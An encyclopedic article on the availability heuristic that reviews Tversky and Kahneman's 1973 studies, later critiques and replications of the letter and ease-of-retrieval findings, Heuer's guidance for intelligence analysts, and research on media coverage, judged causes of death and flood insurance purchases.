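# The availability heuristic: ease of recall, risk perception and fears about AI

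## The 1973 proposal and the letter-position test

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who wonders how many marriages in town end in divorce, for example, thinks of acquaintances and concludes that divorce is common if several divorced couples come to mind at once. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the idea in *Availability* (1973) and ran ten studies on it. Their work became a founding part of the research programme that psychologists call "heuristics and biases". Later researchers used the heuristic to explain mistaken beliefs about causes of death and uneven reactions to disasters. People now use it in arguments about AI, both to explain why the public might fear the technology too much and to explain why it might fear it too little.

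### From memory to judgment

When people face a question about frequency or probability and cannot simply count, they try to recall instances, or only sense how hard that would be. The more easily instances come to mind, the more frequent or probable people judge the event to be. Tversky and Kahneman held that people can judge this ease without recalling anything, just as they can tell that a puzzle is difficult without working on it. Their account also covered associations. If thinking of one thing strongly brings another to mind, a person may conclude that the two often occur together.

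Two of their studies tested whether people can judge how easily things will come to mind. In one, 42 people saw grids of nine letters and had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from each in two minutes; on other grids, they made the words. Across sixteen grids, the correlation between the average guess and the average number of words made was 0.96. When the task was to list members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, the correlation was 0.93. People evidently judge quite well how much they can produce. If the heuristic misleads them, it is because they treat ease as a measure of frequency.

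Judging frequency by ease of recall is usually sound. It is an old law that repetition strengthens associations in memory, and a person who uses the heuristic reasons in reverse, inferring frequent repetition from a strong association. But other things, such as fame or distinctiveness, also make recall easy, and the judgment goes wrong when ease doesn't match frequency. Tversky and Kahneman looked for such cases because a correct answer could come from almost any process, including a good memory for frequencies.

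One of their problems used two blocks of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Both blocks have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹), yet 46 of 54 people saw more in the wide block. The median estimates were 40 for the wide block and 18 for the tall one. They suggest this is because the wide block's eight straight columns are paths visible at a glance, while the tall block has only two such columns.

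### The letter study and the famous names

In the study that went into the textbooks, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether certain letters appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words, ignoring words of fewer than three letters. They used K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more frequent in third position. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask" or "like", but in a typical text K appears third about twice as often as first. Of 152 participants, 105 favoured the first position for most of the five letters and 47 favoured the third. For each letter, a majority wrongly chose the first position, and the median estimate was that the letter appeared there twice as often as in third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

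Nobody in the study measured how easily the words came to mind, so the claim that ease produced the answers rested on its plausibility. Loftus, Wiksten and Abelson (1974), in *Using semantic memory to find vs create a mood*, gave people a letter and a position and timed how long they took to say a word that fitted. People answered reliably faster when the letter had to come first than when it had to come third. In a version where the word also had to belong to a category, such as animals, people failed to answer within thirty seconds on 1.3% of first-letter trials and 11.67% of third-letter trials. These results show that words are easier to recall by their first letter than by their third, but not whether people base their frequency judgments on that ease.

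The famous-names study is better designed in this respect. Tversky and Kahneman played people a recorded list of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men; others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group of listeners wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another group judged whether the list had more men or more women. Of the 99 people in this second group, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

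Listeners could not be expected to notice a difference of one name in 39, but that doesn't explain why their errors went so heavily one way, in line with what the other listeners had recalled. The experimenters also set the true frequencies themselves, so the result doesn't depend on what counts as a typical English text. Because famous names are both easier to recall and recalled in greater number, the experiment could not show whether listeners relied on how easy recall felt or on what they recalled. Later work by Norbert Schwarz and others separated the two.

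In 1991 Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden objected that the five letters in the letter study are atypical, a point unrelated to memory for words. Of 20 English consonants, 12 are more frequent in first position than in third. A person who knows only that consonants tend to begin words, and nothing about K in particular, would do well to answer "first" for most of them, but would be wrong on exactly the five that the experimenters picked. The share of consonants that are more frequent in first position, 60%, is also close to the 67% implied by a 2:1 ratio.

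Tversky and Kahneman chose letters that are more frequent in third position because they needed cases where ease of recall and frequency disagree. But a test needs letters of both kinds to distinguish people who judge by ease from people who rely on a sensible generalisation. Peter White ran such a test in English, using the original five letters and five that are more frequent in first position (F, J, G, M and Q). His participants correctly judged the more frequent position for all five new letters and for N, R and V, but not for K and L.

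### Two measurable versions

Three psychologists in Germany, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, ran the most thorough test of the letter result in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (1998). They saw that "ease" could have at least two measurable meanings, and turned each into a formula for the percentage of cases in which a letter comes first.

Their *availability-by-number* takes the words a person can produce in a short time:

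estimate = words with the letter first ÷ (words with the letter first + words with the letter second)

Their *availability-by-speed* takes the time a person needs to produce a single word:

estimate = time for a second-position word ÷ (time for a first-position word + time for a second-position word)

The test used German and compared first position with second. To fill in the formulas, the researchers had 131 students write down as many words as they could in ten seconds for each letter and position, and timed another 20 students on single words. Averaged over 13 letters, the median estimate of the share in first position was 59.5% by number of words and 63% by speed, and neither measure fell below 50% for any letter. In a large body of German text, the true share ranged from about 10% for C to 99% for G. If people judged by ease in either sense, they should never think a letter is rarer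 in first position than in second, even when it is.

The rival account is that people simply keep track of how often letters occur, while reading for instance, and report the frequencies in a flattened form. Flattening of this sort is common: people overestimate low frequencies and underestimate high ones. In a study of letter frequencies from 1953, Fred Attneave's participants had pulled their estimates toward the average by about 70%. Sedlmeier and colleagues took over that figure and called the result the regressed-frequencies hypothesis:

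estimate = actual − 0.7 × (actual − 50%)

The accounts make different predictions for the letter R. In German, R stands first in about 20% of the cases where it stands first or second. The regression rule predicts that people will estimate this share at 20 − 0.7 × (20 − 50), or 41%, while availability-by-number predicts about 60%. Sedlmeier and colleagues also turned Lopes and Oden's objection into a hypothesis, that people know only the average for consonants or for vowels and pull it toward 50%. This predicts 56.5% for R, as for any consonant. The regression rule therefore predicts that people will say R is more common in second place, while all the other accounts predict that they will say first.

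They ran three studies. In one, 114 students in Salzburg judged eight letters each. In another, 390 students in Munich judged one letter each, so that no one could compare letters. The estimates followed the true order of the letters but were pulled toward the middle, and the regression rule fitted best every time. In the Munich study, the correlation-like measure of fit was 0.65 for the regression rule, 0.46 for the consonant-and-vowel account, 0.45 for speed and 0.35 for number. None of the four consonants that are more frequent in second position (C, R, N and L) had a typical estimate above 50%. In the last study, 77 students first spent 90 seconds producing words for each of several letters and positions, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their estimates for first position rose slightly, but the order of the letters stayed the same.

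This is strong evidence against the idea that people judge letters by counting or timing what they recall. In the comparison, Sedlmeier and colleagues also flattened availability's estimates toward 50% because that improved their fit, and they took the 70% from earlier data instead of fitting it to their own.

However, their rule does not explain the 1973 result, because regression can shrink a difference but not reverse it. If K stands first in a third of the relevant English cases, the rule gives 45%, and people should still have slightly favoured third position. The typical answer in 1973 was 67%. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the original participants may have failed to set aside one- and two-letter words, but they also point out that few such words contain the five letters. Their other suggestion, that the choice of letters was unrepresentative, explains why one would see only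 overestimates of first position, but not why a majority judged first position more common. The different language and comparison position may account for some of the discrepancy, and the original effect may also have been smaller than it looked.

### The replication with 3,088 people

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) provided evidence on that possibility. It repeated ten psychological findings, including the letter study, in 20 university participant pools in the United States and Canada and in an online sample. The letter study was run in English, with the original five letters and a choice between first and third position. Of 3,088 people, 1,612 (52%) favoured first position for most of the letters and 1,476 favoured third, compared with 69% favouring first in the original. The effect size *d*, a standard measure on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large, fell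 from 0.82 to 0.09.

The results also differed by letter. Participants leaned toward first position for K and L and toward third for N, and split about evenly on R and V. This resembles White's result, where K and L were the two letters that people got wrong. These differences count against the idea that first letters are always easier to search by, because all five letters should then lean the same way. They count equally against Lopes and Oden's generalisation about consonants, and regression alone cannot produce the errors on K and L. Perhaps words beginning with K and L are especially easy to find by their first letter, but nobody measured that here, so this is only a guess.

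Ebersole and colleagues also had participants estimate how often each letter appears in one position for every ten appearances in the other. From these ratios they calculated a much larger effect in favour of first position, *d* = 0.50. Both figures could in principle be right, because the average ratio reflects how strongly each person favoured a position, whereas the count of majorities reflects only which position they favoured. A few lopsided estimates for K could change the average substantially.

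The published account of the ratios, however, contradicts itself. Ebersole and colleagues write that people gave the number of first-position appearances for every ten in third position, so an answer of five means that the letter is rarer in first position. Their formula converts five into a score of −1, yet they read negative scores as favouring first position. Either they misdescribed the question or they misread the sign. If they misread the sign, the average participant leaned the correct way. The count of 1,612 against 1,476 does not have this problem and deserves more weight.

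*Availability*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists a single replication of the study, *Many Labs 3*, and labels it "successful". The entry quotes the ratio estimates but not the majority count. The count would have earned the same label under the usual convention of a statistically significant result in the original direction, because with more than 3,000 people even a 52–48 split is unlikely to be chance (p = .015). The label omits that the effect shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and that the replication reused the five disputed letters and so could not address Lopes and Oden's objection.

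### The charge of vagueness

Beyond the dispute over letters, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and others have argued that the heuristic is too loosely described for any result to count against it. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, wrote that heuristics such as availability explain "too little and too much". They explain too little because no one has said when people use them or how they work, and too much because a researcher can fit one or another to almost any finding afterwards. For example, if people overrate K, availability can explain the error because K-words come easily to mind. If they judge N correctly, availability can explain that too, because frequent things are usually easy to recall. In Gigerenzer's view, an indeterminate theory may be worse than a wrong one, since nobody can disprove or even improve it.

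Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in the same issue of the journal with *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They mainly argued that researchers can measure a psychological quality without first having a theory of it, as when they study loudness by asking people how loud a sound is. Kahneman and Tversky made this argument for representativeness, a related heuristic by which people judge probability from resemblance. One group ranked occupations by how well a described person fitted the stereotype, a separate group ranked them by probability, and the two rankings were nearly identical.

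For availability they pointed to another word problem. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimate for "ing" words was nearly three times as high. No argument about sampling letters can make these answers consistent. They also compared their heuristics to the Gestalt rules of perception, such as the rule that people group similar shapes together. Those rules have proved useful for decades without specifying what people will see in every display.

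Gigerenzer accepted that research may start from measurements of this kind, but thought that after 25 years someone should have produced a model of the process. The complaint is fair, but he overlooked a partial answer in the original paper. Tversky and Kahneman had shown people a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and asked about paths that run down the grid through one symbol from each row. Of 73 people, 54 thought that more paths contain six X's than five X's and one O. In fact, 15,625 paths contain six X's and 18,750 contain five X's and one O. When the same problem was presented as a card game, in which six players draw from a deck that is five-sixths X, 71 of 82 people correctly judged five X's and one O to be the more common result. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people tend to judge by availability when they see individual instances, and by resemblance when they are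 told the overall proportion. This is a testable claim about when people use each heuristic.

The two measurable versions show that the heuristic can be refuted in principle. Sedlmeier and colleagues fixed the meaning of "ease" in advance, derived a predicted number for each letter, and found that the predictions were wrong. A defender can still say that they measured the wrong thing, and they concede that they cannot refute every possible form of the idea. The defender's reply has some merit, because availability-by-number has predicted judgments well elsewhere. In *Availability and category-frequency estimation*, Bruce, Hockley and Craik (1991) had people study a list of words and then judge how many examples of each category it had contained. Under certain conditions, the judgments correlated strongly with how many examples people could recall, even after a correction for the true number.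 Recall therefore seems to guide judgments about a list one has just studied, but not judgments about the letters of one's own language. Gigerenzer's criticism stands on this point, because he wanted the theory to specify the sort of thing that would explain this difference.

Word counts and recall times measure ease only indirectly. The 1973 definition refers to ease, which may be something people feel. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an attempt to test the feeling itself with 28 undergraduates. They gave the lowest frequency estimates when they believed that an irrelevant feature of the situation had made recall easier, and the highest when they believed it had made recall harder. This would be expected if people judge frequency by how easy recall feels and correct for that feeling when they think it has another cause, though 28 students is a small sample for that conclusion.

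## Feelings of ease and imagined scenarios

The results of the famous-names study have two possible explanations, because people also recall more of the things that are easy to recall. They may judge by how easy recall feels or by what they recall. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that the second explanation would make the heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge from what comes to mind.

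### Six examples or twelve

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) designed an experiment for which the two readings predict opposite results. They asked students in Germany to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. In pretests, most people could easily produce eight or nine examples but found it very hard to get beyond ten. If students judge by the content they recall, those who describe twelve examples should rate themselves higher, because they have more evidence of being assertive. But they also struggle to find the last few examples, and if they go by that feeling, they may conclude that they aren't so assertive. Other students described unassertive behaviour, for which both predictions reverse.

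The table gives the average self-ratings that Schwarz and colleagues obtained. Higher numbers mean more assertive.

| Experiment | 6 assertive acts | 12 assertive acts | 6 unassertive acts | 12 unassertive acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (40 women, scale 1–10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Second (158 students, scale 1–9) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Third (78 women, scale 1–9), music could not explain the feeling | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
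| Third, music could explain the feeling | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first experiment, students who had just listed twelve unassertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than students who had listed twelve assertive ones. The pattern was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < .07). It reappeared in the second experiment with smaller differences (p < .02). In that experiment, the researchers also checked whether people struggling to think of a twelfth example had written down weaker ones. Two judges rated the last two examples from five people in each condition. The last examples in the long lists were no weaker than those in the short lists, and for unassertive behaviour they were more extreme.

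In the third experiment, all the students listened to meditation music while recalling. Some were told that it helped people remember assertive behaviour, others that it helped them remember unassertive behaviour. Students who easily recalled six assertive acts could credit the music if they believed it helped with assertive memories, and students who struggled to recall twelve could blame it if they believed it helped with unassertive ones. The earlier pattern returned among students who could not attribute the ease or difficulty to the music. It reversed among those who could, so that students who recalled twelve assertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six. Schwarz and colleagues took this to mean that people rely on what they recall once they stop trusting how easy or hard recall feels.

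One comparison in the bottom row doesn't fit that reading. Students who recalled six assertive acts rated themselves at 3.9 on average, while those who recalled six unassertive acts rated themselves at 5.1. If the students had relied on content, the first group should have given the higher rating. The researchers' explanation is that these students discounted the ease of recall so heavily that they doubted the examples were typical. That may be right, but it would mean the students were still reacting to the feeling of ease rather than simply using content. Each average comes from only nine or ten people.

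### The later record

Hundreds of studies have now used this method, asking people for either a few or many examples before they judge health risks, products or politicians. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 582 effect sizes from 263 of these studies and found a medium-sized average effect. They thought that correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) might reduce it by up to a third.

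Weingarten and Hutchinson also examined whether the feeling of ease explains the effect. They used people's ratings of how difficult recall was, which many studies had collected, to calculate how much of the influence of few versus many examples ease could explain. In the conditions meant to reproduce the standard effect, it explained between a third and a half. The rest must have other causes. For instance, people who search for many assertive acts may also recall unassertive ones, or may lose confidence in the examples they have. Even the share attributed to ease is uncertain, because experimenters assign the number of examples at random but only measure the feeling, and people who find recall easy may differ in other ways from people who don't.

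Large replications have given the effect much less support. Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. Six held up, though more weakly than in earlier studies of students. The seventh, ease of retrieval, showed no significant effect among 1,325 people. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, first ran three studies with 343, 350 and 312 people, who had to give reasons for an identification or instances of a weak or strong memory. The number they gave made no difference to their confidence. The researchers then repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and again found no effect. In three of the four studies, people who had to produce more found the task harder, so the manipulation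 generally worked, but it did not change what they concluded.

In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack tried to explain how a medium-sized pooled effect could vanish in the largest samples. A small study reaches significance only if its effect happens to be large, so where journals prefer significant results, published effects shrink as samples grow. A line fitted to this trend estimates the effect that an infinitely large study would find. Weingarten and Hutchinson had made such a correction and still found an effect. Schimmack noticed that their line depended heavily on seven data points with fewer than ten participants each. Six of those came from a single dissertation on 198 children, which analysed the children in small groups by age and topic. When he gave larger samples more weight, the corrected correlation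 dropped to 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.052).

He then assembled a new set of published studies, using only the test that mattered most to each study's claim, and got −0.016. In this set, 83% of the results were significant. He estimated that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published everything, because so many results fell just above the threshold. He concluded that ease of retrieval is, for now, a theory without credible evidence.

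Estimating the effect that an infinitely large study would find requires caution, and large studies may differ from small ones in more than size. But the two big replications need no such correction, and their results are consistent with Schimmack's conclusion. An average effect near zero doesn't rule out a real effect in particular settings. Schimmack himself identified 36 studies with evidence strong enough to survive a stricter threshold, although five were by Lawrence Sanna, a psychologist who later retracted eight articles.

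Two recent sets of preregistered experiments, in which researchers set their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data, looked at new kinds of judgment. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, showed 392 people in total invented brand logos alongside pleasant or unpleasant words. Participants then recalled either one or several of the words and said how much they liked the brand. Recalling several was clearly harder, but it did not weaken the words' influence on liking. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), 128 people wrote either two or six reasons why ambiguous headlines might be true, or why they might be false. The number of reasons had no effect on how credible they found the headlines, but people who argued that the headlines were true rated them 4.92 out of 9 on average, against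 3.65 for those who argued that they were false. The number of reasons also made no difference in a second experiment, which put 135 people under time pressure to push them toward snap judgments.

The main result seems to support the role of content, but participants may also have guessed that their ratings should match the reasons they had just written. And if the amount of content matters, six reasons should have shifted ratings more than two. A defender of the original theory could reply that asking for more examples always adds both evidence and difficulty, and that the two effects might cancel out. This is a fair point about any single null result, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all of them, because the two effects would have to be about equally strong for assertiveness, eyewitness confidence, brands and news.

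Felt ease is still related to people's judgments when nobody manipulates it. In the brand experiments, the words had more influence on people who said that recall had been easy, though in the second experiment this link was no longer quite significant once Ingendahl and colleagues controlled for how much people remembered. MacLeod and Campbell, whose work *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)* takes up, timed people as they recalled an occasion on which some event had happened to them, such as a mutual attraction. The faster people recalled an occasion, the more likely they thought the event was to happen to them again in the next six months. The availability heuristic predicts this result, but it would also appear if people were judging their own lives accurately, because things that happen to someone often are both quick to recall and likely to recur.

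### Where people have no settled opinion

The most plausible defence of the effect is that assertiveness was a poor trait for testing it. Most adults have known for years how assertive they are, so a few minutes of recall will hardly change their minds. Felt ease might matter more when people have to form a judgement on the spot.

Some of the stronger studies fit this idea. In one series that Replication Index singles out, people rated a shop as less expensive after recalling a few of its low-priced items than after recalling many. Schimmack suggests people may have little stable information about a shop to judge from. In another series, people read about tourist destinations in England, later recalled some of what they had read, and said what they would pay for a trip. They too had little stored knowledge to base their answers on.

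*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes another study, by Rothman and Schwarz, in which people with no family history of heart disease felt less vulnerable after listing eight habits that raised their risk than after listing three. People with a family history felt more vulnerable after listing eight than after listing three. Rothman and Schwarz attribute this to personal relevance, which makes people weigh the facts more carefully, but people with a family history probably also had firmer views to begin with. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the strength of people's existing attitudes changed the effect as the theory predicts.

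The preregistered experiments count against this defence. Participants couldn't have had settled opinions of a brand invented for the study, and pilot participants had rated the headlines as neither clearly real nor clearly fake. The results may have other explanations. People who know they saw only a few words may not treat difficulty as informative, and coming up with even two reasons for a headline felt hard, with a median difficulty of 6.83 on a nine-point scale. The defence remains a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests mostly on older studies. A large preregistered repeat of the shop experiment would test it better than another experiment on assertiveness.

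### Judging events by imagining them

Many questions about probability concern single cases, for which there may be no past instances to count. The 1973 paper describes a clinician who hears a patient say he is tired of life and wonders whether the patient will attempt suicide. The clinician should ask how many similar patients went on to do so. But patients who attempted suicide are more memorable than depressed patients who did not, so the clinician may think of them instead. If nearly all of them were severely depressed, he may conclude that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, although only a minority do.

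Some events seem so unusual that even this kind of memory is no help. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people then construct a story leading from the present to the event, and judge the event likely if a plausible story comes easily. In 1982 they named this the simulation heuristic. In their best-known illustration, two travellers share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was late and left five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second man. Both men had missed their flights and had expected to, but it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes sooner than half an hour sooner. This shows that people's sense of what almost happened depends on what they can easily imagine, but not that they judge the likelihood of future events the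 same way.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested that more directly. Earlier studies had found that people who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely, perhaps because they have worked out causes for it. Carroll asked whether imagining the outcome would be enough. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

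Carroll's result has the same ambiguity as the famous names. Imagining Carter's victory makes it easier to imagine again, but it also leaves people with more thoughts of him winning. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 study), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making the imagining difficult for some students. Students read about a disease supposedly spreading on campus, with either familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, or symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to.

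If thinking about an outcome were enough to make it seem likely, both groups should have raised their estimates. The comparison with students who only read the description also helps to address the worry that an inflamed liver sounds rarer than a headache. For these reasons, this experiment is the better of the two tests of the simulation heuristic. But it comes from the same period and style of research as the assertiveness studies, and what happened to those studies is a reason to want a large modern replication before relying on this result.

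### Heuer's advice to intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts often have to judge events with few or no precedents. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to introduce them to the psychology of judgment. In its chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he says availability depends on both how easily people can imagine an event and how many instances they remember. Schwarz and colleagues had earlier tried to separate the two. The difference matters in practice because an analyst whose remembered cases are unrepresentative needs better cases, while one misled by a feeling of ease needs to distrust the feeling.

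Most of Heuer's examples involve personal experience. A smoker whose father died of lung cancer will normally see more danger in smoking than one who knows nobody with the disease, though one more case barely alters the statistics. Heuer asks readers to make the same comparison between a CIA officer who knew Aldrich Ames, a colleague who was spying for Moscow, and an officer who had never met a traitor. He writes that the collapse of the Soviet Union was hard to imagine because it was so unlike the previous fifty years. Afterwards, he writes, a return to communism in Russia was easy to imagine, partly because memories of the old regime were still vivid. He also argues that American leaders deciding on Vietnam were swayed by two precedents that came easily to mind, the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful intervention in Korea. These examples illustrate the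 heuristic but are not evidence for it, and historians could explain the Vietnam decisions in other ways.

Heuer thought that analysts might be less prone to the bias than policymakers and journalists, who have less time to go into detail. But he warned that analysis can also encourage the bias, because writing out a detailed scenario makes the event easier to imagine. CIA analysts who used techniques for exploring unlikely possibilities usually ended up taking those possibilities a little more seriously. He also thought that detailed scenarios mislead people because they miscalculate the probability. If a scenario needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance, its probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and a fourth such step lowers it to 24%. People who roughly average the probabilities of the steps will still think the scenario is 70% likely.

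He advises analysts who notice they are relying on availability to treat this as a "caution flag", and then work out which variables will decide the outcome, how strong they are and how they interact. He reports no test of whether this makes estimates more accurate, and his remarks on other biases are discouraging. When discussing people's tendency to stick too close to a first number, he writes that biases commonly persist even after experimenters have told people about them and asked them to compensate. In another chapter of the book, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published, he concedes that understanding how the mind works does little to overcome hindsight bias.

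The music experiment is slightly more encouraging, since people there seemed to discount a feeling of ease once they had heard about a specific cause for it. An analyst with only a general warning still has to work out whether a scenario comes to mind easily because it is likely or because of last week's briefing. The other half of Heuer's advice, to break the problem into its variables, doesn't require analysts to notice the feeling, but it brings them close to writing the kind of detailed scenario that he believed made events seem more probable.

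## News, disasters and judged risk

Most people have never witnessed a murder or a tornado and know of such deaths mainly from the news. If people rely on the availability heuristic, news coverage should distort their sense of what kills people. This prediction depends on three claims, any one of which could be false: unusual deaths get more coverage than their numbers warrant, the coverage makes them easier to recall, and ease of recall raises people's estimates of how common they are.

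### Forty-one causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. In one experiment, 74 people estimated how many Americans die of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution kills 1,000.

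People ranked the causes of death roughly correctly, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, much as people do with letter frequencies. To find errors beyond this pattern, Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to the estimates and looked for causes that lay far from it. Floods, tornadoes, homicide and accidents lay above the curve, while diabetes, asthma, tuberculosis and heart disease lay below it. The researchers described the first group as sensational and the second as "quiet killers".

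People overestimate homicide only relative to other causes of death with similar frequency, a qualification that textbooks usually leave out. People who had been told the figure for car accidents put homicide at 8,441 deaths a year on average, less than half the true 18,860, but they underestimated most causes of similar frequency by more. They estimated 6,675 deaths from suicide, when the true figure was 24,600, and so wrongly thought that homicide killed more people. For diabetes they estimated 2,138 instead of 38,950. Not all sensational causes were overestimated even in this relative sense, since estimates for lightning were well below what was typical for causes of similar frequency.

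The researchers counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often (278 deaths against 29). It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Of all the single measures, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper best predicted how far estimates strayed from the curve.

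This fits the chain, but the researchers did not measure which news stories people recalled. Horrifying deaths might both attract editors and stick in people's minds for reasons unrelated to newspapers. The researchers told 30 people that publicity, memorability and ease of imagining distort such judgments, and asked them to guard against this. Their answers were no more accurate than those of people who had not been warned, which is discouraging for Heuer's advice to treat availability as a reason for caution.

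### Distorted news and undistorted judgments

Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people misjudge sensational and quiet causes of death differently. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* and also looked for replications. He searched 816 articles and found only two that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for most of the original causes, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland.

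Pachur sorted the causes into 22 dramatic risks and 17 undramatic ones, following the original descriptions, and left two unsorted. He also had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was. He then ranked the causes from rarest to most common by actual deaths, by people's estimates and by media coverage, and put the ranks on a common scale:

relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

In the 1978 data, homicide ranked 29th of 41 by actual deaths, a relative rank of 0.70, and 34th in people's estimates, a relative rank of 0.825. The difference of 0.125 is the distortion in judgment, and Pachur calculated the distortion in coverage the same way.

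The table gives Bayes factors for the drama ratings. A Bayes factor compares how well two models fit the data, here one in which drama matters and one in which it doesn't. Values well above 1 support an effect of drama, and values well below 1 count against it.

| Data | Does drama distort coverage? | Does drama distort judgments? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 28,120 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 62 | 0.14 |
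| Switzerland, 2012 | 19,907 | 0.07 |

The news exaggerated dramatic risks in all three countries, although in Germany the evidence was weak (1.9) when Pachur used his two categories instead of the ratings. Only the Americans of the 1970s clearly misjudged the risks in the same direction. In Switzerland, coverage was measured by the number of deaths people said they could recall from news and entertainment, and these were disproportionately dramatic. People had evidently remembered the coverage, but their estimates did not follow it, which suggests that its influence stopped between memory and judgment.

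Pachur concludes that the media are biased and people's minds are not, which is a little too strong. When he added eight more sets of judgments, for which nobody had measured coverage, the evidence against an effect became inconclusive (0.40 with the categories and 0.67 with the ratings). The ratings also showed a slight effect in the expected direction. Ranks also cannot show exaggeration that leaves the order of the causes unchanged, though Pachur replies that they were sensitive enough to detect the distortion in the 1978 data. A large effect of drama on estimated frequency now looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

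People may judge risks more by cases among people they know than by the news. In all three datasets, causes that people had encountered among family, friends and acquaintances ranked higher in their estimates, even after Pachur took the true frequencies into account. News coverage did not have this effect across the three datasets together.

The German data came from Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, who had compared such explanations directly. They gave 45 people pairs of causes and asked which killed more people in a year; other groups compared cancers or infectious diseases. To predict the choices between causes of death, the researchers had 40 other people write down how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew:

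share choosing A = recalled deaths from A ÷ (recalled deaths from A + recalled deaths from B)

A rival formula predicted people's choices from how often German newspapers mentioned each cause. Personal recall predicted the choices better for causes of death and for infections, and newspaper mentions did well only for cancers. But Hertwig and colleagues found that the regressed-frequencies rule did about as well as personal recall. It is hard to tell which of these two rules people use, because they know more victims of the causes that kill more people (a rank correlation of 0.77).

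These results weaken the claim that news coverage shapes people's estimates of how common a danger is more than they weaken the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman's own example, in 1974, was someone who judges the risk of heart attack by recalling cases among acquaintances. People who do this rely on the content of what they recall, and they seem to give a neighbour's death more weight than a murder on television, which is more discriminating than the original theory suggested. The results also do not rule out that the news affects how worried people are, or which dangers they want the government to deal with, since neither is an estimate of frequency.

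### Buying insurance after the flood

People's behavior after a disaster is another test of how they judge risk. In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther, Paul Slovic and others found that people seemed to overreact to a new disaster, which could also mean that they had prepared too little before it. Kahneman later counted this research among the earliest evidence for availability. Much of the research relied on what people said they would do, and it covered only their immediate reactions.

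In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) followed purchases of flood insurance across most of the United States for up to 28 years. Flood insurance is well suited to studying how disasters affect judged risk because owners decide each year whether to buy it. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it because a home has flooded. Records and maps of flood risk are public, so one more flood adds little information.

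Gallagher found no change in the number of flood insurance policies per person in the years before a flood. The number rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same pattern followed when a community flooded again, and less costly floods had as much effect as costly ones.

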